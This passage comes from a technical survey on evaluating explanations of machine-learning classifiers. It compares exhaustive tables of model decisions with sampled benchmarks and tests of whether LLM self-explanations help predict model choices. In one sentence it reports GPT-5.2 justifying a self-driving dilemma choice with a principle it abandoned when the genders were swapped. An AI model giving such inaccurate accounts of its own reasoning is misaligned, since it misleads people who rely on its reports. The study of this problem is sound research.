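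Even a complete table and tests of a network's internal values may not single out one account of how the network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. They searched it exhaustively for smaller parts that could compute XOR alone, and found many. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by changing the network's internal values and checking whether its output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

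Whether two methods count as different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the angle and midpoint networks carry out the same abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences.

A complete table can refute some claims about a model's reasoning. Suppose a model's explanation for a decision is that it did not use the patient's sex. If changing only the sex reverses the decision, the explanation is false. But even if changing the sex never reverses any decision, the model might still have used it in a way that didn't affect the outcome.

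To test explanations of a model's workings, an evaluator needs models whose workings are known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to make them by obtaining several different readable programs for the same task, then training networks to carry out each one. Two such networks with the same table would make a good test, because an explanation method that gave the same account of both would be wrong about at least one.

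The length of a proof can also measure how much an account of a network's workings adds to its table. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) points out that running a network on every input proves exactly how well it performs, but takes the most computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove something similar with fewer calculations, so a shorter proof indicates more understanding. By this standard, a complete table is an exact proof that requires no understanding. The approach doesn't yet work for large models, because the errors in current accounts are too big to allow a useful proof about the whole network.

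### From two features to two hundred

Nobody can build a complete table for the long documents and conversations that language models usually deal with, but failure on a small table might still predict failure on these inputs. With two to four features, a model has few changes to consider and no irrelevant information to ignore. A model that can't find its decision boundary under these conditions seems unlikely to find it among hundreds of features. Consistent with this, Mayne and colleagues found that the models' minimal counterfactuals were valid more often on the table with two features than on either table with four. This is weak evidence about the number of features, because the three tasks also differ in other ways.

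More features do not always make the problem harder. A long restaurant review might contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a model asked to edit the review so that its own verdict reverses could correctly delete that sentence. No size in a list of 20 house sizes stands out like this. Failure on the house table is therefore better evidence about how a model handles other numerical thresholds than about how it edits text.

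Success on a small table is even weaker evidence. Three features form seven non-empty sets, so if only one set is a sufficient reason, a random guess finds it one time in seven. With ten features, it does so one time in 1,023. A reasoning model could also work through all eight rows of a tiny table in writing, but not billions of rows. The models trained on Opus and Sonnet records did well on the smaller public access policies but were never exact on the one with ten features. Most attribution methods, including B-ReX, also gave results further from the answer key as formulas grew.

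Ootani tested a related kind of transfer by making the models larger while keeping the tasks small. The study was about how networks learn, not about explanations. Ootani tested whether three relationships that held for networks with 12,000 parameters also held at one million and 50 million.

Two of the three relationships held at every size. The first was a limit on accuracy. If a researcher hides whole rows of an addition table during training, they can calculate the best score any method could achieve on the hidden sums, and none of the 144 training runs significantly exceeded it. The second was that the more the task's code for the first digit in a sum differed from its code for the second, the later the networks learned the general rule. The third, which involved a training setting, failed even at the original size when the networks started from scratch.

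The two that survived were the ones calculated from the task's complete table. But the tasks stayed at about 100 inputs, and Ootani notes that nobody has yet done the complementary experiment, in which the model stays fixed while the task grows too large to list.

Solvers can provide exact answers for checking explainers of other systems, even when those systems are far too large to tabulate. Ignatiev and colleagues used their tree ensembles, with up to 60 features, to check the search method from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It found a valid counterfactual for 92% of the decisions but changed 20.6 features on average, while the solver's explanations for the same decisions changed about two. This doesn't make the search method worse in general, because it tries to limit the total size of the changes rather than their number. But an explainer can nearly always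 succeed in changing the decision and still change many more features than necessary.

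## How do complete tables compare with benchmarks built on sampled data?

Most classifiers have too many possible inputs to list, so evaluators usually test explanations on a sample. A sample works for estimating averages, which one missing row barely affects. But one missing row can change which counterfactual seems closest or whether a set of features seems to guarantee a decision.

### What a sample misses

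The heart-disease table has 1,936 rows. Suppose an evaluator queries the model on 200 of them, chosen at random. If a patient has a single minimal counterfactual, the chance that the sample contains it is 200/1,936, or about 10%. If two counterfactuals tie, the chance that it contains at least one is about 20%. To have a 95% chance of including a single minimal counterfactual, the evaluator would need to query 1,840 rows, which is nearly the whole table.

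On average, the nearest counterfactual in her sample is about the tenth nearest in the table. It can never be closer than the table's nearest, so any error makes her overestimate the distance to the boundary and underestimate how far an explainer has overshot it.

In the earlier example, the minimal counterfactual for a house with 3,000 square feet is the same house with 4,500, at a distance of 0.039. An explainer that proposes 5,000 square feet, at a distance of 0.053, has made the house one step larger than necessary. But an evaluator might have only a sample, in which the nearest house with the other decision has 4,000 square feet and a fourth bedroom, at a distance of 0.089. She would then calculate an excess distance of 0.053 − 0.089 = −0.036 and wrongly conclude that the explainer's counterfactual was closer than the minimal one.

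Random sampling is also an inefficient way to check a single counterfactual. Only four houses, those with 2,000, 2,500, 3,500 and 4,000 square feet, are closer to the original than the one with 4,500. Querying the classifier on these four and the proposed house is enough to check the counterfactual. The complete table becomes worthwhile when the evaluator has many counterfactuals to check, because she can reuse every decision in it.

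Guarantees are also hard to verify from sampled data. In the access policy, fixing the tool, the destination and the credentials leaves 1,296 combinations of the other features. If exactly one of them received a different decision, a random sample of 100 would miss it 92% of the time. If all 100 decisions agree, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the combinations are exceptions. That supports the claim that these three features nearly always lead to a block, but they are a minimal sufficient reason only if they always do.

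### What a sample estimates well

Validity is a proportion, and checking each proposed counterfactual takes only one new query to the classifier. If 30% of 200 randomly chosen counterfactuals are valid, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. That margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the input space, so a sample of 200 would work just as well for a classifier with 60 features.

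A random sample can be used to estimate averages, such as the share of applicants who get a loan or a feature's mean attribution over many cases. A Shapley value is also an average, so an evaluator can estimate it from random orders of features and random rows. Quadrupling the number of draws halves the typical error. Feature rankings are less reliable, because a small error can swap two features whose values are close.

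### Keys from a known distribution or rule

A sample of queries supplies decisions but not the correct explanation, so benchmarks built on sampled data need another source for it. Many use artificial data generated for this purpose.

To calculate a Shapley value, an evaluator needs the model's average output over inputs that share certain values. In a real data set, few rows may match, or none. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by generating data from distributions they chose, such as a normal distribution with a set correlation between features. They therefore knew how the other features vary when some are fixed, and could average the trained model's outputs accordingly. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, works with continuous features and can be used to test how an explainer performs as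 features become more correlated. The computation needed for exact Shapley values still grows exponentially with the number of features.

XAI-Bench scores an explainer by the correlation between its attributions and the true Shapley values, so it can miss some errors. Ben, the successful loan applicant, has exact Shapley values of 0 for his job, 3/8 for his payslip and 1/8 for his guarantor. An explainer that doubled these numbers and added 0.1 would report 0.10, 0.85 and 0.35. It would get a perfect score despite wrongly giving credit to his job.

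Other benchmarks take their answer key from the rule that generated the labels, but a trained model may not follow that rule. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, point out that a model can be accurate while relying on features that are only correlated with those in the rule. They also raise this objection against XAI-Bench, but it does not apply to that benchmark's Shapley key, which uses the trained model's outputs.

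Agarwal and colleagues designed their own data and prove that any accurate model trained on such data follows the rule that determines the labels. They generate 5,000 rows with 20 features, grouped into well-separated clusters. Within each cluster, the features are independent and a random selection of them determines the labels. The data therefore lack the correlations that XAI-Bench varies to expose failures.

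*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a paper about a new attribution method, still takes this approach. It also uses 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which only the first five affect the label. The network in its linear test was 92.1% accurate. Some of the network's errors must come from noise that the researchers added to the labels, but the accuracy figure does not show how many, so it cannot establish how closely the network follows the rule.

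### Hidden shapes in images

A black-and-white image of 64 × 64 pixels has 2^4,096 possible versions, too many to list in a complete table. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) instead hid Tetris-like shapes in sets of 40,000 images and trained models to classify each image by its shapes. The answer key for each image was the set of pixels that the shapes occupied. They tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model, and popular methods often did no better than random numbers or an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the model. The benchmark remains in use, for example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

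Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use only part of a shape. One of their scores allows for this by measuring the share of the total attribution that falls inside the shapes, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving out some of the shapes' pixels.

A harder problem is that these benchmarks count a feature as important only if it is associated with the label, statistically or by construction. A warehouse classifier, for example, might decide whether a crate contains anything by subtracting its empty weight from its total weight. The empty weight may have no statistical connection with the contents, but changing it alone can reverse the decision. It would be a relevant feature on a complete table, but by the standard of *XAI-TRIS* an explainer should assign it no importance.

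Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In an image, it could be a background pixel that helps the model correct for lighting. Some of the false positives that Clark and colleagues count may therefore accurately describe their models. Their answer key is suited to studying the data rather than the model.

Newer benchmarks with hidden features also rely on assumptions about the model. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) provides software that places patterns at known points in a time series, because researchers had been writing their own code for this in every study. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests heat maps for image classifiers by pasting circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pictures from *Where's Waldo?*, and assumes that the model bases its decisions on the shapes. The correct explanation is unknown for most models, but under a stated definition an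 evaluator can compute it for any model with a complete table. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it calls the correct explanation for real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined" on the grounds that it depends on what the model has learned.

### Keys from altering the input

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive their reference explanations from the trained model. Their images show artificial birds made of six parts, including a beak, wings and a tail. To measure a part's importance, they remove it, run the model again and record the change in output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble images the model was trained on. The importance values stay correct even if the model is often wrong, as it was on their time-series task.

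Removing one part at a time misses backups, though. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wings, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero in the key. Removing every combination of the six parts would reveal the backup and take 2^6 = 64 queries per image. This would produce a complete table for the parts, although a complete table for the pixels would be infeasible.

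Their test on tabular data already has a small input space, with three features of 101 levels each. That makes 1,030,301 inputs, and the network is small enough to run on all of them. The answer key for each feature is the change in output when that feature drops by one level. The Gradient method, which measures the slope of the output, scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the key. The next best method scored 0.78, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME scored between 0.56 and 0.64.

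This ranking is unsurprising, because a slope and a one-level change are almost the same thing, while Kernel SHAP compares each feature with zero. The two rules can disagree completely. The labels come from the formula

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2),

with a "yes" if the result is above 0.6. For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), setting each feature to zero in turn gives the first feature 65% of the credit. Lowering each feature by one level gives it 1%, because the sine curve is flat at that point. A low score for Kernel SHAP on this test is therefore weak evidence that it estimates its own quantity badly.

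A test in *CAS* (2026) combines sampling with a tiny complete table. Each simulated person has six continuous characteristics and may receive any of three treatments. The researchers sample the people but calculate each person's outcome under all eight combinations of treatments, which gives exact Shapley values. However, these outcomes come from the formula that generated the data, while the values being tested come from a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that learned from the data. A mismatch may therefore come from an error in the forest rather than in the explanation.

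### Counterfactuals without a known best answer

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods for generating counterfactuals on 18 data sets. It measures validity, distance from the original input, the share of features changed, and how typical the new input is of the data. Most methods that explain single decisions reached perfect validity. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changed the fewest features, but no method was best on every measure.

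The distances rank these methods against each other but do not show how close any of them comes to the minimum. CADEX's counterfactuals could be almost minimal or twice as far away as necessary. For small models, an exact solver could compute the minimum distance, as Ignatiev and colleagues showed with tree ensembles.

*CEL* also measures how typical counterfactuals are of the data, which a table of decisions does not show. CADEX's counterfactuals were close but less typical than those of two other methods, PPCEF and CCHVAE. An applicant might prefer a slightly larger change that leads to a realistic financial position over the smallest possible change. An evaluator who scored only excess distance would penalise the more useful advice.

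### Self-explanations of decisions about text

Studies of open text measure whether a model's counterfactual works and how much of the text it changes. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer tested seven models on six data sets. Validity, the share of counterfactuals that worked, ranged from 42% to 99% for film reviews and from 0% to 13% for maths problems. The maths task was stricter because the rewritten problem had to change the model's own answer to a particular number.

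Their results also show why each decision needs a fresh conversation. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model confirmed 86% of its own counterfactuals for maths problems when the earlier exchange was still in its context, but none in a fresh conversation.

Three of their models also took part in the 2025 complete-table test, and both studies asked whether a person earns more than $50,000. When no one asked for a small change, the validity scores were:

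| Model | Open-text descriptions | Complete table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 34% | 89% |

The complete table describes people only by age and education, while the open-text version adds details such as occupation. The added details may have made the task harder for two of the models, although the prompts also differed. High validity on a small table evidently does not guarantee high validity when the same kind of case is described more fully.

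Dehghanighobadi and Fischer write that smaller models tended to produce more valid counterfactuals. This contradicts their main table, where the larger model in a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and tied in one. Kalyvas and colleagues found a much clearer rise in validity with model size, with a correlation of 0.87 across ten models.

Size correlated much more weakly, at 0.32, with how close the edited text stayed to the original. Kalyvas and colleagues state that their closeness scores do not show that any edit is the smallest possible. When they asked the models to name the key words before editing, the edits became smaller but changed the decision less often. The complete tables showed a more extreme version of this trade-off when models were asked for minimal changes.

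### Measuring whether an explanation helps prediction

In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues did not ask models for counterfactuals at all. They tested whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict its decisions. A model first decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the share of correct guesses without explanations and *A*₁ the share with them, the score is

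Normalized Simulatability Gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions less accurate. For example, explanations from Qwen3-32B raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. That is about 10 of a possible 29 percentage points, so the gain is 36%.

The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets. Six of the data sets have 8 to 13 features, and the two records in each pair differ in at most two of them. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. For 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction.

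Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Part of the average gain has little to do with self-knowledge. Without explanations, the predictors predicted a change too often. When the decision stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17–39% of the time, and explanations cut this to 12–20%. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 36% with the models' own explanations and 32% with explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

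The average also hides cases where explanations made readers worse at predicting a model's choices. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had a gain of −30% on the car dilemmas.

### Why useful explanations can go with bad counterfactuals

A positive gain can be consistent with the 2025 complete-table results, in which most of the counterfactuals that models offered as minimal were invalid, because the two tests require different levels of precision. Suppose that only the size of the 3,000-square-foot house varies. The model answers "below" up to 4,000 square feet and "above" from 4,500, but its explanation leads a reader to think that "above" starts at 3,500.

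Of the 19 other sizes on the list, the reader would be wrong about two (3,500 and 4,000) and right about 17. Someone without the explanation who assumed that the decision never changes would be right about only seven. The gain is (17 − 7) / (19 − 7) = 83%, more than twice the best average in the study. Yet a model with the same mistaken belief would give 3,500 square feet as its minimal counterfactual, which is invalid.

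A rough idea of the boundary is therefore enough to predict most decisions, but not to find a minimal counterfactual, which depends on the few rows where a rough idea fails. Mayne and colleagues also grouped numbers into broad bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so their pairs could not test knowledge of a precise threshold. With a complete table, an evaluator could calculate the gain separately for pairs of neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary, to see whether explanations help there too.

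The size of the gain also depends on the reader and the test questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and two language models predict another model's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". Explanations helped both groups. On average, they raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. The two models also gained most on different kinds of variation. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the readers and questions match.

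### Choosing a method

| Method | Exactness | Realism | Inputs it can handle | Cost | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | exact for every listed input | limited, with some unrealistic rows | a few discrete features | one query per row | closest counterfactuals, guarantees, relevance, exact attributions |
| Random sample of queries | estimates with a known margin of error | depends on where the sample comes from | any size | chosen by the evaluator | validity and averages |
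| Known distribution | Shapley values computed from known probabilities | artificial but adjustable | continuous features, in moderate numbers | exponential in the number of features for Shapley values | how well attributions cope with correlation |
| Known rule or hidden shape | exact for the data, assumed for the model | artificial | thousands of pixels | generating data and training a model | whether attributions find the intended features |
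| Removing parts of the input | exact for the removals tried | artificial | large inputs with a few parts | one query per removal | how much each part affects the output |
| Comparison of counterfactual methods | exact validity, no known minimum | mostly real data | dozens of features | seconds to minutes per method | which method makes closer, simpler or more typical changes |
| Predicting decisions | an average that depends on the reader | mostly real cases | anything a reader can understand | several model calls per pair | whether explanations help people or models predict |

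A complete table is worth building when an evaluator needs to prove that a counterfactual is the closest one, that certain facts guarantee a decision, or that a classifier never uses a feature. A random sample can disprove these claims but cannot prove them. A table also helps the evaluator find out why an explainer fails, because the evaluator can rule out an error in the answer key.

Sampled data are better than complete tables for measuring how often explanations fail on the cases a system actually receives. For example, an evaluator testing explanations of decisions about hospital patients should use records of such patients. For documents and images, some form of sampling is the only choice.

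Using complete tables alongside sampled benchmarks can show whether an easily computed metric is trustworthy. The evaluator first applies the metric to explanations of a small classifier and compares its rankings with those from the complete table. If the metric ranks worse explanations higher, she has good reason to doubt it on larger inputs. Good results support using the metric on larger inputs, but less strongly than bad results count against it.

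She can also build a complete table around a real case. A loan application might have 30 fields, too many to tabulate. If she varies four of them, with five values each, and keeps the other 26 as the applicant filled them in, she needs 5^4 = 625 queries. The table then gives exact answers about those four fields for this applicant. Repeating this for a random sample of applicants would show how often an explainer gets such answers right, although each table would miss any counterfactual that changes one of the other 26 fields.
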